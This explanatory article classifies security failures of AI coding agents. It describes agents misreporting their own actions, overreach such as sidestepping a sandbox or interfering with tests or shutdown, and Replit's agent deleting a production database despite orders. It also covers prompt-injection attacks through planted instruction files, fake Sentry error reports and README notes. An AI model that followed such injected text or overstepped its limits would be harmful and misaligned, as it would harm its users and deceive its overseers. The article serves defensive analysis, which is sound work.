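# Prompt injection and restriction bypass in AI developer tools: how to classify reported incidents and when they warrant alarm

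## AI developer tools and the restrictions placed on them

AI developer tools are programs that use a large language model to help people write software. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides their history into code completion (2020–2022), chat assistants (2022–2024) and, since 2024, tools that read files, run shell commands, browse the web and change code with little supervision. In these newest tools, called coding agents, the model chooses which actions to take and acts on the results. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor.

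Vendors and users put restrictions on coding agents. A restriction here means anything meant to limit an agent, from a sentence in a prompt to a rule that the operating system enforces. Most alarming reports about these tools claim that a restriction failed, and the significance of such a claim depends heavily on which restriction it was.

### A failing test, step by step

When a developer starts a coding agent from a terminal in a project folder and types "fix the failing test", two programs work together. The model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers, takes in and produces text but cannot directly act on the developer's machine. The harness runs on that machine and sends text to the model, reads the reply, and carries out the actions specified in it.

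The harness first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will work from. This includes the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, any guidance file in the project, the developer's request, and any attached files or web pages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that coding assistants place these attachments before the developer's request.

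The model replies with a request to run `npm test`, the usual way to run a JavaScript project's tests. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness then stops and asks the developer for approval. Anthropic's documentation reproduces the prompt, which shows the command, the description "Run the test suite", and three options: yes, no, and yes without asking again about commands of that form. If the developer agrees, the harness runs the command under the developer's own user account. Anthropic notes that without a sandbox (an enforced limit on what the process can reach), the command can write anywhere that account can. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file defines as its test script, so a developer who doesn't know the project can learn little from the command itself about what it will do.

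The test output goes back into the context. The model then requests the failing file, proposes an edit and reruns the tests. This loop continues until the tests pass or the agent stops.

After a few rounds, the context holds a lot of text that the developer has never read. Some of it may come from strangers, through README files, code comments, issues, pull requests, dependency documentation and manifests, web pages, or tool descriptions. Maloyan and Namiot list all of these as routes for prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions from a source that has no authority over it. The model receives everything as text, and according to Unit 42 it cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

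### Instruction files, tool servers and plugins

An instruction file is a text file in a project that a coding agent reads as guidance, such as which test command to use or which naming style to follow. Examples include `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, Cursor's `.cursorrules` and Copilot's `copilot-instructions.md`. Teams write these files for their own convenience, but the files are stored in the repository, so anyone who downloads a stranger's project also downloads that stranger's guidance for the agent.

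Tool servers extend what an agent can do. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs such as an issue tracker or a database. An MCP server can offer read-only data, reusable prompt templates, and tools, which are functions the model can call. The model reads each tool's description when deciding what to call. A server's supplier therefore provides both text that enters the model's context and code that runs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts local MCP servers outside its sandbox, with the developer's full access.

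Plugins bundle MCP servers, skills (packaged instructions for a type of task) and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points). These extensions receive little vetting. Anthropic checks connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not security-audit any MCP server.

Four parties influence what an agent does. The user sets the task and owns the machine. The vendor supplies the harness and the system prompt, and often the model. An outside content author wrote the README, issue or web page that the agent reads, and has no authority over the agent. A component supplier published a package, server or plugin that somebody chose to install. Maloyan and Namiot likewise distinguish attackers who can only place content from those who can publish tools. The distinction matters because a content author has to get the model to do something, whereas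 a supplier's code can run without the model's involvement. A repository owner may be both, providing a README for the model to read and a configuration file that starts a server.

### What each restriction can stop

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection, which concerns what a model decides, from execution security, which concerns what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. Rashidi concludes that a well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, and that an attacker who fully controls the model gains nothing if the system blocks the action.

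#### Training and written instructions

Trained refusals depend entirely on the model. Vendors train models to decline certain requests, and researchers have proposed training them to rank the system prompt above user messages and user messages above tool output. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that such ranking reduces attacks but does not eliminate them. Refusals can also vary with how a request is made. Unit 42 describes an assistant that refused a harmful question in its chat window but answered it through auto-completion.

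An instruction in CLAUDE.md shapes what the model attempts, but according to Anthropic it does not change what Claude Code permits. The same is true of a limit that a developer states in conversation, such as "don't push". In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions and treats such a limit as a reason to block actions that violate it. But the classifier rereads the limit from the transcript at every check, so it can lose the limit if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for developers who need a guarantee.

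#### Approval prompts

Software enforces the pause at an approval prompt, but whether to approve the action is a matter of judgement, and another model increasingly makes that decision instead of a person. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode, which uses a model in this way, would become the default on several Claude Code plans. It is now the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

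Anthropic argues that people were not really reviewing Claude Code's actions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), developers approved 97% of prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier caught 89% and missed 11%. The approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are presumably harmless. The experiment is better evidence, though it comes from the company that ships the feature, and paid testers may well click faster than developers with their own files at stake. Even so, boredom alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

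The classifier does not review reads or most edits inside the project folder. Anthropic explains that the harness removes tool results from the requests that Claude Code itself sends for review, so text on a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly. The classifier does receive the contents of CLAUDE.md.

Codex has a similar option that sends approval requests to a reviewer agent. The agent reviews only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, so work inside the sandbox proceeds without review.

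#### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

The harness enforces these lists, and the model cannot override them. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require the user's approval, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Rules match the text of a command, so a rule against `git push` misses the same operation written with an extra option in the middle. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against reading a secrets file stops the agent's file tools and recognised commands like `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

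Rashidi reports a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. A system called ShellSieve had a language model propose ways around the lists, then ran the proposals in a sandbox to see which worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the class of bypass.

Allow lists fail when they permit too much. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets an agent run any Python program it writes.

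#### Workspace trust

Workspace trust is a prompt where the developer confirms that a project folder is safe, after which the tool follows more of the folder's contents. In Claude Code, a project's allow rules take effect only after the developer accepts the prompt, but its deny rules apply either way because they can only restrict the tool. Codex may run in read-only mode until the developer trusts the folder.

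Software enforces the gate, but a person decides whether to open it, usually early and with poor information, so the wording of the prompt matters. *TrustFall*, by the security company Adversa AI, criticised Claude Code 2.1 for replacing a warning about MCP servers with a general "Quick safety check" that did not mention them, even though a malicious repository could include files that approved its own server in advance. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, which some sessions skip. That prompt helps only if the project's files cannot approve the servers in advance. Timing also matters. Anthropic has patched two flaws, both listed by Rashidi, that let a project act before the developer had confirmed trust.

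#### The operating-system sandbox

The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the running process, so they hold "regardless of what the model chose to run", in the words of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, and don't depend on anyone's reading of a command. In Codex, every program the agent starts inherits the sandbox, so the test runner from the example can rewrite source files in the project but cannot write to the rest of the home directory or contact the internet.

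Codex allows broad read access because compilers and build tools need files from all over the machine. In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, OpenAI accepts that files containing API keys may stay readable as a result. OpenAI also describes how an agent could cause harm without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox, by altering a code formatter in the project folder that the developer's editor later runs outside the sandbox.

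Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The agent may also ask to retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Depending on the settings, a person, the classifier or an existing allow rule approves the retry.

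#### Limits on network and credentials

Anthropic argues that a sandbox should restrict both file and network access, because an agent with open network access can send out anything it can read, and one with open file access can alter the files that enforce the network restriction. Codex turns off network access for commands by default and answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains. The index reduces contact with live pages, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

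The strongest way to protect a credential is to keep it away from the agent. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine. A proxy outside the machine attaches them to requests, and the machine holds only a short-lived substitute. Credentials on a developer's laptop are rarely separated from the agent this cleanly.

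### Defaults, and why "the guardrails were broken" says little

Codex and Claude Code, the two products with the most detailed documentation, start with quite different restrictions. The Codex column describes local use as OpenAI documented it in mid-2026, and the Claude Code column describes interactive sessions in autumn 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers approval requests | A classifier model, except where a rule sends the question to the user | The user, unless they turn on the reviewer agent |
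| Sandbox for commands | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | Anywhere the user account can, while the sandbox is off | The project and temporary folders, except protected paths such as `.git` and `.codex` |
| Network access for commands | No enforced block while the sandbox is off | Off |

Copilot also asks for approval before it uses tools, unless a settings file turns this off. Maloyan and Namiot describe how Copilot could edit that file itself until Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025.

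Suppose the session with the failing test ends with the developer's cloud password on a stranger's server. The headline might be that the guardrails were broken, which could mean several different things. The model may have followed an instruction in a README while the sandbox was off, when only its training could have prevented the leak. The developer or a classifier may have approved the command. A rule may have blocked one download program, and a script made the connection without it. If the developer had trusted the folder, an MCP server supplied with the project could have sent the password without involving the model. Or a process may have got through a network block that was switched on and correctly set, in which case a boundary enforced by the operating system actually failed.

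Knowing which product was involved is not enough to tell which of these happened, and the settings change quickly. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that Codex had retired its `untrusted` approval policy by late August, though OpenAI's documentation still listed it as an option in June. A developer who had relied on that policy to check edits inside the sandbox would have had to write new rules to get the approval prompts back.

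## How prompt injection, jailbreaks, sandbox escapes and misconfiguration differ

"Prompt injection" and "jailbreak" describe how somebody got a model to misbehave, while "sandbox escape" and "misconfiguration" describe what happened to a barrier around the model. One incident can be both a prompt injection and a sandbox escape, and a lot of confused reporting comes from treating these terms as competing explanations. Specialists also disagree about how to define some of the terms, especially prompt injection and jailbreaking.

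### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. His collection of posts, *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), starts with an experiment in which Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. At the time, programmers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, so any user could override those instructions. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and poorly written code passes them to the database.

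Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, complained that people who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that "prompt injection" meant feeding a bad prompt to a chatbot. That is closer to jailbreaking, and in March 2024 Willison published a post to distinguish the two terms. Willison defines a jailbreak as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. An attack that doesn't involve this combination isn't prompt injection. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, had reached a similar view a month earlier, after long treating jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection.

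Willison cared about the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection because the stakes differed. A jailbroken chatbot mostly produced embarrassing screenshots, whereas an injected email assistant could forward its owner's password resets to a stranger. Coding agents have narrowed that gap, since a jailbroken agent can act as well as talk. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the use of an agent's tools among a jailbreaker's possible goals. But the user of an injected agent is usually the victim, whereas a jailbreaker wants the forbidden result.

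Coding agents also change who counts as untrusted. In Goodside's example, the hostile text came from the user. But a developer who runs a coding agent on their own laptop is the person the agent is supposed to obey, so it is more useful to ask whether the source of the text has authority over the agent. Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text from a source without that authority as an instruction and follows it. A jailbreak occurs when a user gets a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A programmer who talks Claude Code out of a refusal has jailbroken it. If a stranger's code comment gets Claude Code to upload a file, that is prompt injection, even if the model would have uploaded the same file at its user's request.

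The code comment is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without access to the agent leaves an instruction in content the agent will read. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, credit Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues with showing that this works. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues used it to compromise real applications. This form matters most for coding agents because they read so much text written by strangers.

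Prompt injection doesn't require an attacker. Willison describes a case in which someone asked a documentation assistant about the meaning of life. The assistant's search returned the release notes for one of Willison's programs, which included a sample prompt telling a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. The model treated the sample as an instruction.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify jailbreaks

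Two reference lists shape how security teams use these terms. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a Top 10 of risks in applications built on language models. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, the catalogue that contains the jailbreak entry. Fogel (2025) reported in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* that both lists class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

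Fogel is right about OWASP, whose *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection". But the claim doesn't match MITRE's current ATLAS entry. ATLAS lists jailbreaking (AML.T0054) separately from prompt injection (AML.T0051). MITRE defines a jailbreak as getting a model to ignore or override its safety behaviour so that it produces outputs it should withhold. The definition includes altering a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. This requires no prompt, so jailbreaking as MITRE defines it can't be a subset of prompt injection. Fogel may have been working from an older wording.

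MITRE's ATLAS gives prompt injection and jailbreaks separate numbers, but the categories overlap. Its *LLM Prompt Injection* entry covers direct and indirect injection, plus prompts triggered by a user action or system event. *Indirect* covers prompts that arrive through a separate data channel, such as a website or database, and may be hidden from the user, which is the ordinary meaning. But *Direct* includes a user misusing a model to generate harmful content, which most people would call a jailbreak, so an analyst could file the same act under either number.

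There is a decent case for grouping prompt injection and jailbreaking under one heading, which is probably enough for a list of ten risks. Both attacks work by giving a model crafted input, and Fogel accepts that grouping them simplifies the taxonomy. Willison also concedes that they overlap a lot. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking text can also defeat a model that screens for injections.

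The main reason to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaks is that they need different defences. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and in how they handle input, but preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

Fogel adds that jailbreaks and indirect injections look different. A jailbreak has to work against the model's training, so it often contains visible signs of that effort, such as role-play set-ups or disguised text. A good indirect injection asks for something the agent does every day. Fogel's example is a line in an email asking an assistant to include the subject lines of recent messages in its reply. Only the source of the request makes it an attack, so a filter that looks for hostile wording will let it through.

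Readers of incident reports are better off keeping the terms separate, because they describe problems for different people. If a user persuaded the agent to do something it would normally refuse (a jailbreak), the vendor has a problem with abusive customers, whereas if instructions in a README caused it to do so (prompt injection), the customers have a security problem.

The scope of OWASP's number one risk, prompt injection, has also changed somewhat between editions. According to SC Media, OWASP linked prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and distinguished direct from indirect injection more clearly in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that a third edition came out on August 4, 2026. Invicti (2026), a security vendor, notes that the entry now also covers attacks that cross between media such as images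 and text, instructions that persist in an agent's memory, and the damage an agent can do once compromised.

### Why models mix up instructions and data

SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, even if it looks like a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that language models have no equivalent.

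David C concludes from how models work that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text encoded as numbers, and predicts the next token. In a coding session, the whole context becomes one such sequence. Training a model to give some sources priority over others helps, as does marking the parts that are only data. But the model processes the markers in the same way as a stranger's README, and nothing forces it to treat the marked text only as data.

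In a 2022 post, Willison hoped to prevent prompt injection with a version of GPT-3 that would accept instructions and data through separate inputs. OpenAI already offered a model with separate inputs, but injections in the data input still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current model designs. Willison and David C therefore agree on most of the substance, although Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection and David C attacks that comparison. David C objects that the name "prompt injection" leads experienced web developers to expect a cure.

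Later experiments, which Willison also describes, suggest that models identify the source of text partly by its style, a failure the researchers call role confusion. The researchers took text written to pass as a different role in the conversation and rewrote it to look less like the expected format for that role. The meaning stayed the same, but the average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%. This doesn't provide an easy defence, because attackers choose the style of their text and will choose one that works.

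David C suggests thinking about prompt injection in terms of the confused deputy, an older idea in computer security. A confused deputy is a program with powerful permissions that a less privileged person tricks into using them. For example, an office print service might be able to read every file on the network and print any file an employee names. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file could then ask for a printout of it. This is easy to fix by having the service check what the employee is allowed to read before printing.

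A coding agent resembles the print service. It usually has many of the developer's permissions, and anyone whose text it reads can try to make a request. But unlike the print service, which can identify the employee who sent each request, a model can't reliably identify whose instruction it is following. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what a confused model can do.

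One such limit, suggested in an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to what that person would be allowed. This seems workable for an assistant that sorts email but would be drastic for a coding agent. An agent that opened the README of a downloaded package would lose the ability to run commands, since no developer would let its author run commands on their laptop. Codex and Claude Code are far less strict. They let the agent keep working and rely heavily on restrictions around it, so how those restrictions fail matters a great deal.

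### When a barrier fails, or was never there

A sandbox escape is an effect outside the sandbox that the sandbox should have prevented. A command that reads a key file elsewhere on the machine hasn't escaped Codex's sandbox, because that sandbox permits broad reading. A Claude Code command hasn't escaped either if the user allowed it to run again outside the sandbox.

A sandbox escape doesn't require prompt injection. ATLAS has listed "Escape to Host" as a separate technique since February 2026, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS, includes a demonstration against OpenClaw, an AI agent that people host themselves. When the victim clicked a malicious link, the researcher's code stole an access token, used it to turn off the agent's confirmation prompts, and escaped the agent's container. The token gave the researcher direct control of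 the settings, so the researcher didn't need to fool the model.

In a trust handoff, the agent writes something the sandbox allows it to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later runs it. In OpenAI's example, the agent alters a code formatter that the developer's editor then runs. The agent's code runs with the developer's full permissions even though the operating system enforced every rule correctly. Whether this counts as a sandbox escape depends on what the vendor said the sandbox would prevent. Calling it a trust handoff describes the mechanism without deciding that question.

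Misconfiguration means that people set a restriction wrongly or not at all, so the agent has no working barrier to get past. The OpenAI users who allowed every command beginning with `python` clearly did this. Defaults are harder to classify, because a developer who leaves Claude Code's sandbox off, as installed, has arguably configured nothing wrongly. Calling the result misconfiguration blames the developer, while calling it a design choice blames Anthropic. A careful writer would state who chose the setting and let readers decide who is to blame.

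An untrusted component is a tool, package, plugin or extension that was malicious from the start or changed after someone approved it. Such a component may cause harm without the model making a bad decision, and so may an ordinary software flaw. The two bugs that let a project act before a Claude Code user had confirmed that they trusted it were familiar programming errors.

Overreach is when an agent knowingly goes beyond the scope its user gave it, without an attacker telling it to. For example, an agent overreaches if it has read "don't touch the live database", recognises that its next command would do so, and runs it anyway. Deleting the live database after mistaking it for the test copy is an error, not overreach. The two can be hard to tell apart, and an investigator needs the transcript from before the action to do so. The agent's explanation afterwards is poor evidence, since Wang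 and colleagues found that agents often misreport what they did.

### The root-cause labels of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University applied a scheme of this sort to 253 publicly reported incidents. For each incident, they recorded where the agent was working, the root cause, any adversary, and the harm. They also noted whether an agent's decision caused the harm and whether reproducing the incident would require training a model. The adversary could be the author of some content, the supplier of a component, someone talking to the agent, or the agent's owner. Each root-cause label completes the sentence "The agent's action produced the harm because ..."

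| Root-cause label | The agent's action produced the harm because... | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | it followed text from a web page, issue, document, tool output or similar source | Prompt injection |
| Untrusted component | a tool, package, extension or rule file was malicious, or changed after approval | Untrusted component |
| Unchecked authority | it took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | Missing restriction, sometimes a misconfiguration |
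| Wrong target | it acted on the wrong database, path, recipient, account or amount | Mistake |
| Goal overreach | it went beyond its assigned scope to reach a goal, for instance by interfering with tests or its own shutdown, or by breaking out of a sandbox | Overreach |
| Instruction disregard | it broke an explicit limit from its user or owner | Overreach if it did so knowingly, otherwise a mistake |
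| Fabrication | it stated something false and someone relied on it | False statement |
| Failure escalation | its attempt to recover from an error grew into the harm | Mistake |
| Manipulation | a person or agent in conversation persuaded or pressured it | Jailbreak or direct prompt injection, depending on who was talking |
| Platform flaw | the vendor's own infrastructure failed | Software flaw or misconfiguration |
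| Malicious operation | it did what a malicious owner wanted | Misuse |

When an incident fits more than one label, as many do, Wang and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. They use the label "unchecked authority" only when no other fits.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of a company called SaaStr during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. The user had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission, which suggests "instruction disregard". Its development work shared a database with the live site, which suggests "wrong target". It also had credentials for the production system and nothing to stop it using them, which looks like "unchecked authority". The tie-break rule drops that last label if either of the others applies, even though withholding the credentials would have prevented the deletion.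 Counts based on these labels will therefore understate how often agents have too much power.

Hostile instruction files are also hard to classify. Wang and colleagues treat a malicious rule file as an untrusted component, presumably because the tool loads it during set-up, but a malicious README as an untrusted instruction. Both are text that has no effect unless the model follows it, so it seems more consistent to call both prompt injection. The counterargument is that a developer who marks a folder as trusted has arguably given its instruction file some authority.

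The labels are fairly reliable, but less so for the root cause than for whether there was an attacker. Two language models labelled the incidents separately, a third settled their disagreements, and one of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with the attacker and root-cause labels in all of them. In a more informative check, the third model relabelled 72 incidents without seeing the earlier answers. It agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them but on the root cause in only 55, so roughly a quarter of the causes changed. Small differences between categories in a catalogue like this probably don't mean much.

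### Five questions for sorting a report

The scheme also has no field for the restriction that failed. For a reader trying to work out what a report about a coding agent describes, that is often the most useful thing to know. Five questions cover it along with the rest:

1. Who wrote the instruction that the agent followed? If it was a stranger whose text the agent read, this is prompt injection. If it was the user, it may be a jailbreak or simply a bad order. If nobody told the agent to do it, the candidates are a mistake and overreach.
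2. Which restriction failed? The answer should be specific, such as a trained refusal, an approval prompt, a command rule or a network block. "Guardrails" is too vague to be useful.
3. Did that restriction work as configured? If it did, the fault lies in the settings or the design, which points to misconfiguration or a trust handoff. If it didn't, an enforced restriction has a software flaw, and the result may be a sandbox escape.
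4. Was there an attacker? This needs its own answer because, as the gerbil shows, an agent can follow a stranger's text that nobody meant as an attack.
5. Did the model choose the harmful step? If other software carried it out, a model that makes better decisions might have interrupted the chain earlier but could not have refused that step.

"Unknown" is an acceptable answer to any of these questions. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the model's version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Without those details, the first and last questions often have no firm answer.

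### A worked example

Suppose a developer downloads an open-source project, marks the folder as trusted in their editor, and asks a coding agent to set the project up. The agent runs commands in a sandbox that lets them write only inside the project folder and blocks network access. The project's README contains instructions for AI tools to create a settings file that names one of the project's programs as the editor's code formatter. The agent creates the file. When the developer later saves a code change, the editor runs the supposed formatter outside the sandbox, and the program sends the developer's cloud password to a stranger's server.

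The instruction came from the README's author, who had no authority over the agent and meant harm. The restriction that failed was the model's training, which should have stopped the agent from obeying. The sandbox worked as configured, because the settings file was inside the project folder. The editor also worked as configured, because the developer had told it to trust the folder. The model wrote the file but never handled the password, and the editor and the malicious program carried out the later steps.

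| Part of the incident | Label | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Indirect prompt injection | A model that ignored the note |
| Failed boundary | Trust handoff from the sandbox to the editor | A rule against writing editor settings, or an editor that asked before running a new formatter |
| Harm | Theft of a credential | Keeping the password off the laptop |

"AI agent steals password" would be a misleading headline for this incident. "Prompt injection leaks password" is accurate, but it suggests that the whole problem lies with the model. The same theft would have needed no AI if the attacker had put the settings file in the project from the start. Here, the agent created the file after the developer had decided to trust the folder, so even a careful inspection beforehand would not have found it.

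Small changes to the incident would change its classification. If the README's author had been honest and the formatter had a bug that deleted files, the agent would still have followed a stranger's instruction, but there would be no attacker and the harm would be lost data. If the developer had asked for that formatter by name, there would be no prompt injection, and the malicious program would be an untrusted component. If the sandbox had been off, the agent could have run the program itself without a handoff, and the remaining question would be who left the sandbox off.

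Suppose instead that the vendor had listed editor settings as protected and the agent managed to write them anyway. The sandbox would then have a software flaw, and because the stolen password left through a program running outside it, the incident would be a sandbox escape under any definition. In the most worrying version, there is no note in the README. The agent can't finish its task inside the sandbox, works out that the editor will run whatever the settings file names, and writes the file to get around the limit. This is overreach, and the boundary fails in exactly the same way as in the original story.

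Wang and colleagues' scheme would record the original story as an untrusted instruction, with a content author as the adversary and data disclosure as the harm. It would not record the handoff, so a reader of such a catalogue can learn how often third-party text starts an incident, but not how often a sandbox or an editor then allowed the damage.

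## Demonstrations of prompt injection against coding agents

A demonstration here means an attack that researchers carried out on a shipped product, choosing the product, the settings and the hostile text themselves. They can watch every step, whereas anyone who investigates an incident afterwards has only the records that survive. Researchers published several demonstrations against coding agents between June and October 2026. All of them relied on indirect prompt injection, and the hostile text reached the agents through instruction files, error reports, READMEs and a project-tracking service.

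### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

One of these studies began with an attack on a real computer. Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents for its customers, stopped a customer's agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. Nobody knew how the 13 KB file had got there. It was written for Codex and looked like a dull set of engineering guidelines.

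Forever published its findings on October 22, 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Its researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, suspect that a website delivered the file. Common browsers can save a download without asking where to put it, and operating systems that warn people before they run a downloaded program don't warn them about a text file. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration page that saved a harmless file this way. So a website could have delivered the customer's file, at least with some browser settings, but there's no direct evidence that one did.

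#### The reproduction on Codex

Weizman and Samet ran the customer's file against Codex in an isolated virtual machine. The attack works only if the user starts Codex in the Downloads folder and has worked there before, because Codex follows instruction files only in trusted folders. Any request then triggers the attack. Before starting on the user's task, Codex added a tool server to its own settings and installed the package named in the file. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions also ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

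The researchers wrote that Codex "ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts", which is slightly imprecise. Most of their tests replaced the malware with a harmless program that opened the calculator, and they ran the real package only once. The substitution probably matters little, because the agent's mistake was to install something on a stranger's orders, whatever it contained. npm has since removed `function-color`, so the customer's file should no longer work as written, but an attacker could easily name another package.

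More importantly, Help Net Security doesn't say which sandbox and approval settings Codex was using. With Codex's default sandbox on, changing the machine-wide settings and downloading a package should both have needed approval. Perhaps the sandbox was off, a person or reviewer agent approved the steps, or Codex found a way around the restriction, which would be quite different failures. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Weizman said that agents in the Downloads research had also bypassed their safeguards without asking permission. That is some evidence that Codex found a way around the restriction, but Weizman didn't specify which agent or which safeguard.

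#### A different attack on Claude Code

Weizman and Samet had no attacker's file for Claude Code, so they wrote their own `CLAUDE.md`. They found Claude Code much harder to fool, and the attack that eventually worked had a different goal. The file called for a small settings change, supposedly to use a company's internal gateway, that would send Claude Code's requests, each carrying the user's login token, to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. When the researchers replayed a captured token, Anthropic's service treated them as the victim, so they took over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

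Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like this, and it often refuses changes that look wrong, but it made this one about half the time. Running code on the victim's machine was harder. The attacker's server could pose as the model and request commands with the sandbox turned off, but normally only after the user restarted Claude Code in that folder. The file was also designed to avoid this wait by getting Claude Code to start a helper agent that would connect through the attacker's server immediately. In about a fifth of tests, this allowed code to run within the same session.

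Press accounts disagree about what the 50% figure measures. Clubic applies it to the whole chain of steps, Mynavi News to running remote code, and Help Net Security to the settings change. Help Net Security's reading seems more likely because there is a separate, lower figure for running code in the same session.

The two headline rates, 90% and 50%, don't show that Claude Code is almost twice as safe as Codex, because they come from different attacks. An unknown attacker wrote one file to install a package, and two researchers wrote the other to redirect traffic. None of the three outlets gives the number of attempts, the model or the product version.

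#### Who is exposed

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That seems too generous, since a vendor could keep instruction files and still make its agent ignore any it finds in Downloads, or require a person's approval before the agent changes its own machine-wide settings. Instead, according to Clubic, both companies currently advise users to start agents from the relevant project folder and to keep approvals and the sandbox on. Forever adds that anyone who finds a planted file should replace their login token.

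About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and the company counted more than 1,300 launches of Claude Code there. The habit is clearly not rare, although companies that pay to have their agents monitored may not be typical. Far less is known about how many Downloads folders contain a hostile file. Forever's study reports one, which is evidence of an attempted attack in the wild. Forever blocked that attack, and the study's success rates all come from the company's own tests.

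### Agentjacking through fake error reports

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites send error reports to Sentry from their visitors' browsers, so the key for sending them is visible in each site's code, and anyone can use it to submit a fake error. Tenet, which specialises in securing AI agents, put a command in a fake report and formatted it like Sentry's advice on fixing the error.

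The attack works only if a developer has connected a coding agent to Sentry and asks it to fix unresolved errors. The agent then fetches the fake report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with the developer's permissions. Tenet named this "agentjacking". The agents ran the command even when Tenet had told them to ignore untrusted data, which is further evidence that written instructions are a weak restriction.

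Most coverage repeated three figures from Tenet: 2,388 exposed organisations, an 85% success rate, and more than 100 agents that acted on its fake errors.

The first figure is Tenet's count of organisations with a public Sentry key that would accept a fake error report. Sentry designed those keys to be public. The count doesn't show how many of the organisations had a coding agent reading their errors, which is what would make them vulnerable.

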